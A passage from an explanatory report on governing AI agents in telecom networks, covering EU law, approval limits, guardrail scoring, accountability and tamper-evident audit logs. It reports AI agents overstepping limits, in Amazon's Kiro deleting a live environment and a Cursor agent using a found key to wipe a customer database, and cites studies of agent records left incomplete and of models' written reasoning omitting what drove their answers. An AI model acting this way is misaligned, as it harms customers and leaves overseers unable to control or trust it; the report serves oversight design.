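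The original supplier then ceases to be the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. Under the 2026 amendment, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. None of this applies if the supplier clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Such a clause in a supply contract could therefore leave an operator with a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to meet them.

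The provider of a high-risk agent must have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI model or tools built into the agent. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs. This is one of the few places where the law requires a model's developer to deal directly with the agent's provider. It does not require the developer to deal with the operator, unless the operator is also the provider.

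### When the duties start

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

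The high-risk rules apply to agents already in use before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If a supplier has lawfully sold one copy of a type and model before the deadline, later copies of the same design are exempt too.

An AI agent may not keep this exemption for long. Suppliers update agents often, and replacing the underlying model could well be a significant change, though the amendment leaves this unclear. An operator that wants to rely on the exemption will need to know which version it had in December 2027 and what has changed since.

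### The agents in the example outage

The high-risk duties have not taken effect, so they would not apply to either agent if the example outage happened today. After December 2027, they would probably still not apply to the energy-saving agent, because its purpose is efficiency and its action alone endangered nobody.

The routing agent would probably fall outside them too if the Commission kept its draft unchanged. But twelve emergency calls failed and the delay injured a caller, which is more than minor service degradation. A regulator or court could conclude that the agent's failure endangered health and safety, which is the condition in Article 6(1b). The agent would be high-risk only if the operator was also a critical entity and the exemption for older systems didn't apply. Supplier B would then have the provider's duties, and the operator would have the deployer's.

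The supervising agent that the operator lacked might be more likely to count as high-risk than either of the agents it would check. If its supplier sold it to keep emergency calls connected, its stated purpose would be to protect people. That purpose fits the act's definition of a safety function, but it doesn't clearly meet the draft's requirement to protect the network's physical integrity.

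## Setting the agent's authority and naming accountable people

Whether or not the AI Act classes an agent as high-risk, the operator decides what the agent may do. It makes most of these decisions before the agent goes live, roughly in this order:

1. Which actions may the agent take? An energy-saving agent needs to put equipment to sleep and wake it, but it doesn't need to change traffic routes.
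2. On what equipment? The operator can exclude backup gateways, for example, or a mast that provides the only coverage in a valley.
3. At what hours, and how much at once? Traffic is lightest at night, but fewer engineers are on shift to notice a mistake.
4. With what permissions? The agent's login should allow the chosen actions on the chosen equipment and nothing else.
5. Which actions need a person's approval each time, and which can go ahead under a standing approval?

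Permissions enforce the limits on actions, equipment and hours. An agent told not to touch backup gateways can still put one to sleep if its login allows it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its "autonomy", which is how far it decides for itself. An operator can narrow either one. A routing agent with great freedom to plan is fairly safe if its login covers only a few spare links.

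Operators can also let an agent draft a change without letting it apply the change. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) treat drafting and applying as separate powers in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of 185 papers, standards and other records. For each level of autonomy, they recommend an "assurance contract" that specifies the permitted tools, the evidence the agent needs before acting, the checks it can't bypass, and the duties to roll back changes and keep records. They found fairly strong evidence on agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less on agents that change settings. Evidence that an agent diagnoses faults well therefore doesn't show that it can repair them well.

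### What a standing approval should contain

IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement: a person may approve every action, significant steps, or only critical steps, or may observe while the agent works. Standing approvals belong to the last two, where most actions go ahead without anyone checking them first.

A standing approval for "routine energy saving" does not make clear whether it covers a backup gateway. A better approval would name the actions, the equipment, the hours and the largest number of users the agent may affect. It would also set conditions on the rest of the network, for example that no other agent plans to use the equipment that night.

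The approval should expire on a set date, or sooner if the supplier changes the agent or its model. NGMN points out that an agent that learns after deployment may no longer pass the tests it passed before.

### Grading actions by criticality

Operators need a way to decide which of an agent's actions a person should see. The most detailed proposal for telecoms is *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, by Sharma of the equipment supplier Ericsson (July 2026). Before an agent's decision reaches the live network, software scores the proposed action on six dimensions and adds the weighted scores, for a maximum total of 21.

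In Sharma's worked example, an energy-saving agent plans to switch off an idle cell (the area one set of radio equipment covers) that provides the only emergency coverage nearby. The table shows Sharma's scores for that case, followed by scores for the example outage on the same scale.

| Dimension | Range | Weight | Sharma's idle cell | Gateway put to sleep at 02:10 | Traffic moved at 02:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
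| How much of the network the action affects | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Type of action, from reading data to shutting down | 0–4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Importance of the service | 1–4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent's autonomy | 0–2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| How hard the action is to reverse | 0–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unusual pattern of recent actions | 0–2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 13 | 10 | 8 |
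| Class | | | Critical | High | Medium |

The outage scores assume that the operator has not divided its network into slices, which are virtual networks for particular kinds of service. Sharma's method gives the service a default score of 2 when the network has no slices.

Each class brings a different check:

- Low (0–4): the action goes ahead at once, and the software logs it.
- Medium (5–8): the software compares the action with limits that the operator has set, such as a range for transmission power or a minimum number of active cells.
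- High (9–12): an independent validator, which can be another AI model or a set of rules, must agree.
- Critical (13 or more): at least two of three validators must agree, or all three if the action affects an emergency service.

In the worked example, one validator approves the action because the cell carries no traffic. The other two reject it because of the emergency coverage, so the software blocks the action and alerts the operator.

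The method does less well on the example outage. Moving the traffic cut users off, yet it scores lower than putting an unused gateway to sleep. The method only checks a medium action against preset limits, and passes it automatically if nobody has set one. The change would have gone through unless an engineer had thought to write a rule against sending traffic to sleeping equipment.

Sharma's separate check for conflicts between agents probably wouldn't have caught it either. It compares decisions still waiting to run, and the gateway had already been in sleep mode for twenty minutes. Sharma acknowledges that the check covers only contradictory changes to the same setting on the same equipment.

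If the operator has marked the gateway as carrying emergency calls, the traffic move scores 11 instead, and a validator that looks up the gateway's current state should reject it. Whether 60,000 people lose service could therefore depend on a label someone chose months earlier.

Sharma reports no test on a live or simulated network. To evaluate the system, Sharma matches the checks to six known kinds of attack and to articles of the AI Act, then works through the one example. That example scores exactly the minimum for the critical class, and Sharma warns that small changes in the weights can move an action from one class to another. Sharma recommends running the system in logging-only mode first, which seems wise.

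The paper also gives inconsistent rules for high-class actions when no suitable validator is available. One passage requires the software to refer the action to the operator, while another lets it fall back on the medium check. An operator adopting the method should choose referral, because the fallback would weaken the check on the actions that need it most.

Even a critical action can go ahead without human involvement if enough validators agree. This would not satisfy the UK's two-person rule for significant changes.

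### Safeguards before, during and after an action

NGMN recommends a longer set of safeguards. Before acting, an agent must prove its identity and show that it has permission for each technical step. It gets access only when it needs it, and that access expires on a timer so that no unused permission remains after the task. The agent then tests the change on a digital twin. Before any commands reach live equipment, an output check looks for ones the model has made up. For critical changes, NGMN suggests adding human approval or an automated certification step.

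The reliability of a rehearsal depends on how current the digital twin is. A twin last updated at midnight would have shown the gateway as awake, and the 02:30 change would have passed the rehearsal.

While the agent acts, monitoring software compares its behaviour with what the operator expects, and can contain the agent or roll back its changes. Engineers also need a way to stop it. NGMN wants this "kill-switch" to shut the agent down in an orderly way that protects the live network and saves the logs, because an agent that stops halfway through a change could leave the network in a worse state. Staff can use the switch, or software can trigger it when a measurement crosses a limit.

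Afterwards, staff review the agent's actions using the records described in "Keeping records that show what the agent did". The results feed into a trust score, and an agent that performs well can be given more autonomy. NGMN suggests starting agents under human supervision and relaxing it gradually. This is sensible for common tasks, but hundreds of nights without incident reveal little about how an agent will behave in a rare combination of conditions.

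Much of this is still a goal. NGMN acknowledges that many of the interfaces engineers would need don't exist yet, and that current industry frameworks don't adequately cover how engineers receive warnings, check an agent's decision or override it. An operator that names a human approver today may have to build its own interface for that person.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

The best-documented dispute over an agent's authority comes from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use the system for 13 hours, four people told the Financial Times.

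The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's report that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave them the same permissions. It adds that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior AWS employee described this outage and another one as "small but entirely foreseeable".

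Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error" and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a public statement, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

AWS said in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, though users can configure which actions it may take. The published accounts don't show whether the engineer approved the deletion or had configured Kiro to act without asking. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted anything.

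The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of two regions in mainland China. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. A much larger AWS outage in October 2025 was unrelated to Kiro, and Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software.

The two sides also disagree about the other incident, which the Financial Times linked to a tool called Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the incident happened elsewhere in the company.

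#### What "user error" implies

Calling an outage "user error" attributes it to the engineer and whoever set the permissions, while "AI error" attributes it to whoever built the agent. Amazon employed the engineer, set the permissions and built the agent, so it was responsible under either label. When an operator buys its agents from a supplier, the label could decide who bears the loss. "User error" would leave the loss with the operator, while "AI error" would support a claim against the supplier. Suppliers, including Amazon, which sells Kiro to other companies, therefore have a commercial reason to prefer "user error".

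Both descriptions can be true, because the agent chose to delete the environment and its excess permissions allowed it to. Gizmodo accepted Amazon's point that a person could have made the same mistake, but noted that in this case the agent made it.

Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Only the company could impose that control, which suggests that the problem went beyond one engineer. Managers had also set a goal for 80% of staff to use Kiro each week, according to Engadget. In a regulated network, "user error" would be an awkward defence, because an operator that blames misconfigured permissions is admitting that its own access controls failed.

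A later dispute at Amazon concerned an AI tool's advice rather than an agent's action. After several outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon said that only one involved AI, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them, Fortune (2026) reported, citing CNBC. By Amazon's account, a person made the harmful change, so the case counts as human error. But a fair judgment of the engineer also requires asking why the company's tool gave outdated instructions.

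### The PocketOS deletion

In a second case, an agent found permissions that nobody meant to give it. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, had a coding agent working in a test environment. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live customer database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent used a digital key it had found in an unrelated file, and that the deletion took nine seconds. Some rental firms could not find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars.

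The company's founder, Jer Crane, had configured the agent with explicit safety rules. The rules didn't stop the agent, because the key gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its cloud host.

Railway had offered keys with narrower access, but its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious, as Abdelwahab acknowledged on the company's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. The company recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface.

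Railway, Crane and the company that makes Cursor each had some control over what happened, and Crane called the failure industry-wide. But a delay before deletion would have protected the data regardless of who was to blame. Operators can apply the same idea to networks by making the most damaging actions slow and easy to reverse. This works less well for traffic routing, because reversing a mistake after five minutes doesn't help emergency calls that have already failed.

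### Who should be named

Each agent needs an owner, meaning a manager who decides what it is for, sets its limits and can withdraw it. The owner needs enough authority to switch the agent off even when it is saving money. Where several agents share a network, somebody also has to be responsible for how they interact, even if each agent already has a careful owner.

Someone other than the agent's owner should grant its standing approvals, because an owner who has promised savings from the agent may be too willing to widen its authority. The approver should know which other agents can affect the same equipment and should sign by name, because a signature from "network operations" makes it hard to find out later who considered the risk.

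IMDA's framework recommends allocating responsibilities clearly inside the company and among its suppliers. It is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence, but a regulator or claimant can use it as a list of questions to ask. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, launched the framework in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. The section "Recovering the loss from suppliers and insurers" covers the terms that bind suppliers.

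In the EU, responsibility also reaches the board. Article 20 of NIS2 requires member states to ensure that a company's management body approves the security measures taken under Article 21 and oversees their implementation. Management bodies "can be held liable" if the company breaches Article 21 (RGPD, *Article 20 Governance*). Their members must also take training so that they know enough to identify risks and assess how the company manages them (*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, 2022). NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, says in its guidance for boards that this places accountability "where it belongs", at the highest executive level.

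Article 20 doesn't require directors to approve every agent or action, but the limits on an agent that can change a live network are surely among the measures that Article 21 requires. A board should therefore approve at least the rule for which kinds of action can run under a standing approval, and should ask for regular reports on how that rule works. Directors who only approved a budget line for "AI-driven automation" would find it hard to show that they oversaw those limits. How far they are personally liable depends on national law, and "What regulators have penalised after outages" covers the penalties that individuals have faced.

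### The moral crumple zone

Naming an accountable person can also misplace blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it.

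One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on their control panel had misled them. The light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

Experiments on how people judge self-driving car crashes give the argument some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and the researchers varied which was a human and which was a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine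 less.

The participants were members of the public responding to short stories about cars. A telecoms regulator has engineers, documents and months to investigate, so it may be less prone to this bias. But a manager looking for an explanation the morning after an outage may be just as prone to it as the participants.

The person closest to an automated system's failure is sometimes partly to blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. US accident investigators faulted the driver's inattention but also criticised the company's weak oversight of its drivers. The driver deserved some blame, but Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a machine that rarely needed help.

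#### When approval works

Human approval can work when reviewers have enough time, enough information and the power to refuse. Elish's argument is therefore not a reason to distrust approval altogether, though some people take it as one.

Time limits how many of an agent's actions engineers can review. Reviewing T-Mobile's 30,000 winter-storm antenna adjustments for one minute each would have taken an engineer 500 hours. Operators that want meaningful review have to reserve it for a small number of actions, and IMDA suggests those that are high-stakes or irreversible.

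Reviewers also skip checks they know they should make. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 software developers in which 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to their projects. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code-checking tool, but the gap is still large enough to worry an operator that relies on a night-shift engineer's approval.

How much an approver knows about a change depends partly on how the approval request is designed. The law firm Withers, summarising the Singapore framework, notes that approval requests should include context and be easy to digest. For the 02:30 change, a useful request would have shown the gateway's current state and the number of users affected. A request that showed only "optimise route, confidence 94%" would have encouraged the approver to accept the change without checking it.

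The power to refuse an agent's requests is harder to measure. IMDA recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If an engineer approves a thousand requests in a row, the requests may all have been sound, or the engineer may have stopped reading them. An operator could check by occasionally inserting a proposal it knows to be wrong. It should also make sure nobody loses a bonus for refusing a change that would have saved electricity.

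Without these conditions, an approval step adds a person to blame without making the network much safer. The operator would do better to forbid the action or put a hard limit on it.

### Authority in the example outage

The operator made its main mistake before 02:10, by approving the two agents separately. Without needing advanced AI, it could have required the energy-saving agent to check whether another agent might need the gateway, or the routing agent to confirm that the gateway was awake.

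Both actions also had the wrong kind of approval. Putting one idle gateway to sleep was a reasonable candidate for standing approval, as long as backup gateways had their own rule. Standing approval was unsuitable for moving so many users at once, at least without an automatic check of the destination and a trigger to reverse the move if calls began to fail.

The night-shift engineer, who approved neither action, is most likely to be unfairly blamed for the outage. Blaming the engineer for a slow recovery could be fair, but only if the engineer had a clear warning, a working override and the authority to use it.

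The manager who signed the standing approvals bears more responsibility, particularly if they knew that both agents could affect the same gateway. If it was nobody's job to know that, the people who designed the approval process are responsible for the failure, along with the management body that NIS2 required to approve and oversee the process.

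## Keeping records that show what the agent did

Even an operator that set careful limits for its agents has to show, after an outage, what those limits were and whether the agents kept to them. To show this to an investigator, it needs an audit trail, which is an ordered record of which agent acted, who authorized it, what it was allowed to do, what information it had, which policy and model version it was using, what command it issued and what changed as a result.

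Answering each of these questions requires at least one field in the log. The table gives the value of each field for the example outage. The details, including the midnight inventory, are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Question | Field | Energy-saving agent | Routing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When? | Entry number and time | 48,211, at 02:10:04 | 48,874, at 02:30:11 |
| Which agent? | The agent's own identifier | energy-saver-03 | router-01 |
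| On whose authority? | Approval and who signed it | Standing approval 14, signed by the network manager | Standing approval 22, signed by the same manager |
| For which task? | Trace identifier | T-5501 | T-5518 |
| With what information? | Inputs, with their source and age | Gateway 2 has carried no traffic for 30 minutes (live measurement) | Gateway 2 is awake (inventory copied at 00:00) |
| Under which rules and model? | Policy and model versions | Energy policy 12; supplier A's model 4.1 | Routing policy 31; third company's model 2.8 |
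| What command? | Command, target and values | Put gateway 2 to sleep | Move the traffic of 60,000 users to gateway 2 |
| What effect? | Result that the equipment reported | Gateway 2 asleep, no users affected | No response from gateway 2, 60,000 users without service |
| Has anyone altered the log? | Hash of the previous entry | 7c1e… | b04a… |

The two entries show that both agents had permission and that the routing agent relied on an inventory two and a half hours old. Without the recorded inputs, an investigator would see only that an agent had sent traffic to a sleeping gateway for no apparent reason.

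In an audit record, the exact values in a command matter as much as its type. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of common rules for identifying agents. According to a summary by API Evangelist, the rules require audit records to include the agent's identifier, the party it acts for, the resource, the decision and an identifier that links related records. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) found that the minimum fields in the draft's next version include the requested action but not the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. On a network, an entry reading "reroute traffic, permitted" would omit the gateway the traffic went to.

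A list of the agent's permissions can't replace these entries because, as Zhao explains, only a record of the run shows which of the actions allowed by its configuration the agent took.

### Tracing a request through several agents

When agents assign work to each other, the command that reaches the equipment may come from an agent that never saw the original request. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that each party should record its own actions and that a shared trace identifier should link the records. Applied to a customer's fault ticket, this would work as follows:

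1. The ticketing system gives the request an identifier, such as T-6000, and records who made it.
2. The supervising agent sends the task and the identifier to the radio agent, and records that it delegated the task.
3. The supervising agent queries the core-network agent under the same identifier.
4. Whichever agent makes the repair attaches T-6000 to its command, and the equipment stores the identifier with its own record of the change.

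A search for T-6000 then returns the whole chain, even if three suppliers built the agents. The proposal also passes along who is acting and on whose behalf. Without this information, an investigator could see that the radio agent made a change but not whether the supervising agent had asked for it.

Companies don't yet reliably keep records that show what an agent did. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents pass instructions and credentials along chains whose trust relationships are "rarely cryptographically verified", and that companies rarely assign responsibility for each handover.

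A trace identifier wouldn't have connected the two actions in the example outage, because neither agent sent the other a request. The investigator would have to search the records for gateway 2. That works only if both suppliers' agents use the same name for the gateway and their clocks are synchronized.

#### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

A log also fails to show who acted if it identifies only an account that several agents or people use. In Zhao's invented example, a company's mail gateway shows that four emails left an agent's account, but the agent's log contains three. The records can't show whether the agent sent the fourth without logging it or a person used the same account.

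It is worse for an agent to use an engineer's login, because its actions are then logged as the engineer's. If the routing agent had used the night-shift engineer's login, the 02:30 entry would make it look as if the engineer had cut off 60,000 users. The operator would need other evidence to clear the engineer and would struggle to tell whether an agent or a person caused the outage, which was the central dispute over Amazon's Kiro.

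Kasselman and colleagues would give each agent exactly one identifier, along with short-lived credentials that prove the agent controls it. They advise against fixed digital keys, which convey no identity, so a log can show that someone used a key but not who used it. They would also keep credentials away from the language model so that nobody can trick it into revealing them.

#### Recording approvals

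The record of an approval should come from a system that the agent doesn't control. Zhao compares two emails that an agent sent, only one of which met the company's policy. For that email, a separate authorisation server had recorded a person's approval, naming the recipient and the attachment. The agent's own chat window had logged a click on "confirm" for the other email, but the server had no matching approval.

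A standing approval, or one that covers a batch of actions, can still be checked as long as it is specific enough for an investigator to compare it with each command.

### Making changes to the log visible

An operator also needs to show that nobody altered the log after the outage. The usual method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, links its log entries in this way:

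1. The software calculates the hash of entry 48,874 from the entry's contents, its number and the hash of entry 48,873.
2. It stores the result in entry 48,875 and uses it to calculate that entry's own hash. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.
3. Suppose someone later edits entry 48,874 to make the inventory look current. The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 48,875.
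4. To hide the mismatch, that person must recalculate entry 48,875, then entry 48,876, and so on to the end of the log.

Adding a secret key makes this harder, because only someone with the key can calculate valid hashes. In a test reported in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), the software detected all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in such logs. However, each log had only ten entries, and the simulated attacker didn't have the key.

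After an outage, the operator may have the strongest reason to alter the log, and it holds the key. It could rewrite one entry and recalculate all the later ones, or cut off the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a similar log for AI tools in biology, notes that a shortened log still passes verification.

The operator should give an outside party the log's latest hash and number of entries. Any version of the log the operator produces later must then match them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including trusted timestamping services and public append-only logs. A hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, so confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse.

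A hash lodged with an outside party protects only the entries made before it. An operator that lodges one every hour, on the hour, could rewrite the 02:10 and 02:30 entries until 03:00. Lodging a hash every minute would cut that window to a minute and add little data, since a typical hash is 32 bytes long. The connection to the outside party shouldn't depend on the network that the agents manage, because an outage could cut it off when it is most needed.

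### Finding what the log left out

Hashing can't reveal an action that was never logged. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the "harness", the software that runs an agent, passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the record. They made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and adding a sentence the model never wrote in the other 14. The hash chain passed verification every time because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

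Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. In one set of 28 runs with unmodified software, 19 records lacked calls that the model had made. The harness had rejected those calls without recording them or the rejections.

Comparing the harness's record with a second one kept outside the harness detects alterations far more reliably than reading the log carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, the most reliable AI reader detected 49% of the altered copies, and panels of three people detected 37%. In a separate test, comparing the two records detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

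These experiments used coding tasks, but networks may be easier to check. Gateways and controllers often keep their own logs of the commands they receive, so the second record may already exist. The operator should check each record for commands missing from the other. A command that appears only in the gateway's log points to a gap in the agent's record, while one that appears only in the agent's log may never have reached the gateway. The comparison is much less useful if the agent's supplier can edit both logs.

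An operator may want to tell a regulator that every change the agent made on the night of an outage stayed within a standing approval. A single change outside the approvals would make this claim false, so to prove it the operator needs evidence that no change is missing from its records. Zhao shows why the agent's own log can't provide this evidence. Suppose the agent makes only the changes it logs on one night, and on another makes the same changes plus a forbidden one that it leaves out of the log. The two logs are identical, so no test that uses only the log can distinguish the two nights.

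If the records for one hour are lost, investigators should treat that hour as "undecidable" rather than assume that the agent broke its limits. Losing the records may still be a failure in itself.

### What a complete record can't show

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not show what caused the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models are old and neither was running a network, but the result is a good reason for investigators not to accept an agent's explanation without other evidence.

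Readers also tend to give too much weight to an agent's own words. Dai and colleagues asked AI models to investigate agents' records and say which of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own account. The models overstated the share with such support by 18 to 55 percentage points.

Written reasoning is weaker evidence than the inventory and the command, but it is still worth keeping as a lead. If the routing agent wrote that gateway 2 had spare capacity, an investigator would know to check where that claim came from and would find the old inventory.

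Rerunning the agent doesn't settle the question either. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe agents based on language models as "non-deterministic", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the outage, and the network will have changed. The log could therefore be accurate even if the agent picks a different gateway on a rerun. If the agent picks gateway 2 again, that shows only that the original choice was not a freak result. The log needs to contain the model's actual output as well as the inputs and settings needed for a rerun.

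Similarly, an approval record can show that a manager signed standing approval 22 but not whether the manager understood that the routing agent might use a sleeping gateway. Methods that calculate blame from logs, such as Audita, are limited by these same gaps ("Working out what caused the outage").

### How long to keep the records

The AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk systems, but they don't apply until December 2027, and most network agents probably fall outside that class. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the act doesn't prescribe a format or, for most systems,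 specific fields. A log could therefore satisfy Article 12 without recording the destination gateway.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, as the appliedAI Institute explains. Providers that are financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. The July 2026 amendment did not change any of these rules.

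Sector rules can require more. The UK's telecoms security regulations of 2022 require operators to keep records of access to security critical functions for at least 13 months. The government's code of practice describes automation as likely to be such a function, so the requirement may well cover an agent's records even though no AI law applies to them.

Storage is cheap enough to make a poor excuse. Suppose the operator's agents take 2,000 actions an hour and each entry takes up 20 kB:

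2,000 × 24 × 20 kB = 960,000 kB, or 0.96 GB a day

Six months of entries come to about 176 GB and 13 months to about 380 GB, so either would fit on a laptop. Storing everything the model read for six months would take only about 9 TB, even at 1 MB per action.

Six months may be too short for other reasons. An investigation can last longer, so the operator should suspend deletion as soon as a serious outage begins. Claimants may also seek the logs in court ("Deciding who compensates users and businesses"). The operator needs to keep standing approvals and old policy versions for as long as it keeps any log entry that refers to them. If standing approval 22 was seven months old when the outage began, an operator that deleted every document after six months would have lost the evidence of what the agent was allowed to do.

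### The state of the standards

Common logging standards would let an investigator combine logs from different suppliers without first converting their formats. Several are in development, but most were still drafts in autumn 2026.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, reached its final draft stage in August. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers logging capabilities and a common way to structure the information. A European standard, EN 18229-1, is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act and was awaiting approval in late September. The German engineering association VDE says its draft covers how to choose which events to log and what to include in the instructions for deployers.

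The most advanced work on agent identity is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One of its working groups adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version in September. The draft combines existing login and permission standards rather than inventing new ones. *Assembly Required*, an IDPro article by one of the drafters, argues that the industry has "an assembly gap" and not a lack of standards. That seems fair for identity but less so for logging, where basic questions, such as which fields to require, are still open.

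Individuals have submitted other proposals to the IETF. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with mandatory fields and linked hashes. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) would give each agent on a shared platform an identifier that is never reused, so an old log entry could not appear to refer to a newer agent. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, also began a project on agent identity in 2026.

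#### TM Forum's evidence project

The telecoms industry's own effort is a TM Forum project called *Zero-trust agents for Autonomous Networks*. "Zero trust" means that the network checks every agent and every action, even those already inside it. The project has four parts:

- Identity: only approved agents can operate.
- Policy: software checks each action against set limits.
- Observability: staff can follow what agents do across the whole chain.
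- Evidence: critical decisions leave a record for auditors.

Members demonstrated the system at TM Forum's conference in Copenhagen in June 2026, where the project won an award. They admitted agents to a controlled environment, verified their identities, enforced policies while the agents ran, and generated evidence from start to finish.

TM Forum's account doesn't report results from a live network or a test in which investigators used the evidence to reconstruct an outage. The project aims to get agents into governed production "in hours" but hasn't yet done so. Three guides, on managing agents, policy and connections, and three new software components were proposals without final document numbers. An operator could use the four parts as a checklist when buying an agent, but couldn't yet cite the project as proof that its own records would withstand scrutiny.

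The project also attaches evidence mainly to critical actions. Putting an idle gateway to sleep might not count as critical, but the example outage can't be explained without a record of that action.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A detailed log can contain personal data, such as engineers' names, customers' phone numbers and the locations of emergency callers. The 2026 amendment makes clear that EU law on data protection and the confidentiality of communications still applies to personal data processed under the AI Act. An operator can't keep everything forever just because an investigator might need it.

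The operator can avoid much of the conflict by leaving out data it doesn't need. Explaining the example outage requires the number of users on gateway 2 but not their names. The operator can encrypt any necessary personal data and store it separately. *aiAuthZ* describes a log that erases this data after a set period but keeps the hashes and the decisions, so the chain still passes verification. The hashing needs some care, because anyone can work out a phone number from a simple hash by trying every possible number.

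Trade secrets are harder, because the withheld information may be what the investigator needs. Supplier B may regard its agent's instructions and written reasoning as confidential, and the operator may not want suppliers to see its network layout. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes encrypting each entry so that its owner can disclose some entries without revealing the rest. Supplier B could then release only the 02:30 entry, but it wouldn't have to. Zhao advises buyers to ask suppliers who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. The time to ask is before signing the contract, because during an outage the operator would depend on supplier B's goodwill.

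## Reporting the outage on time

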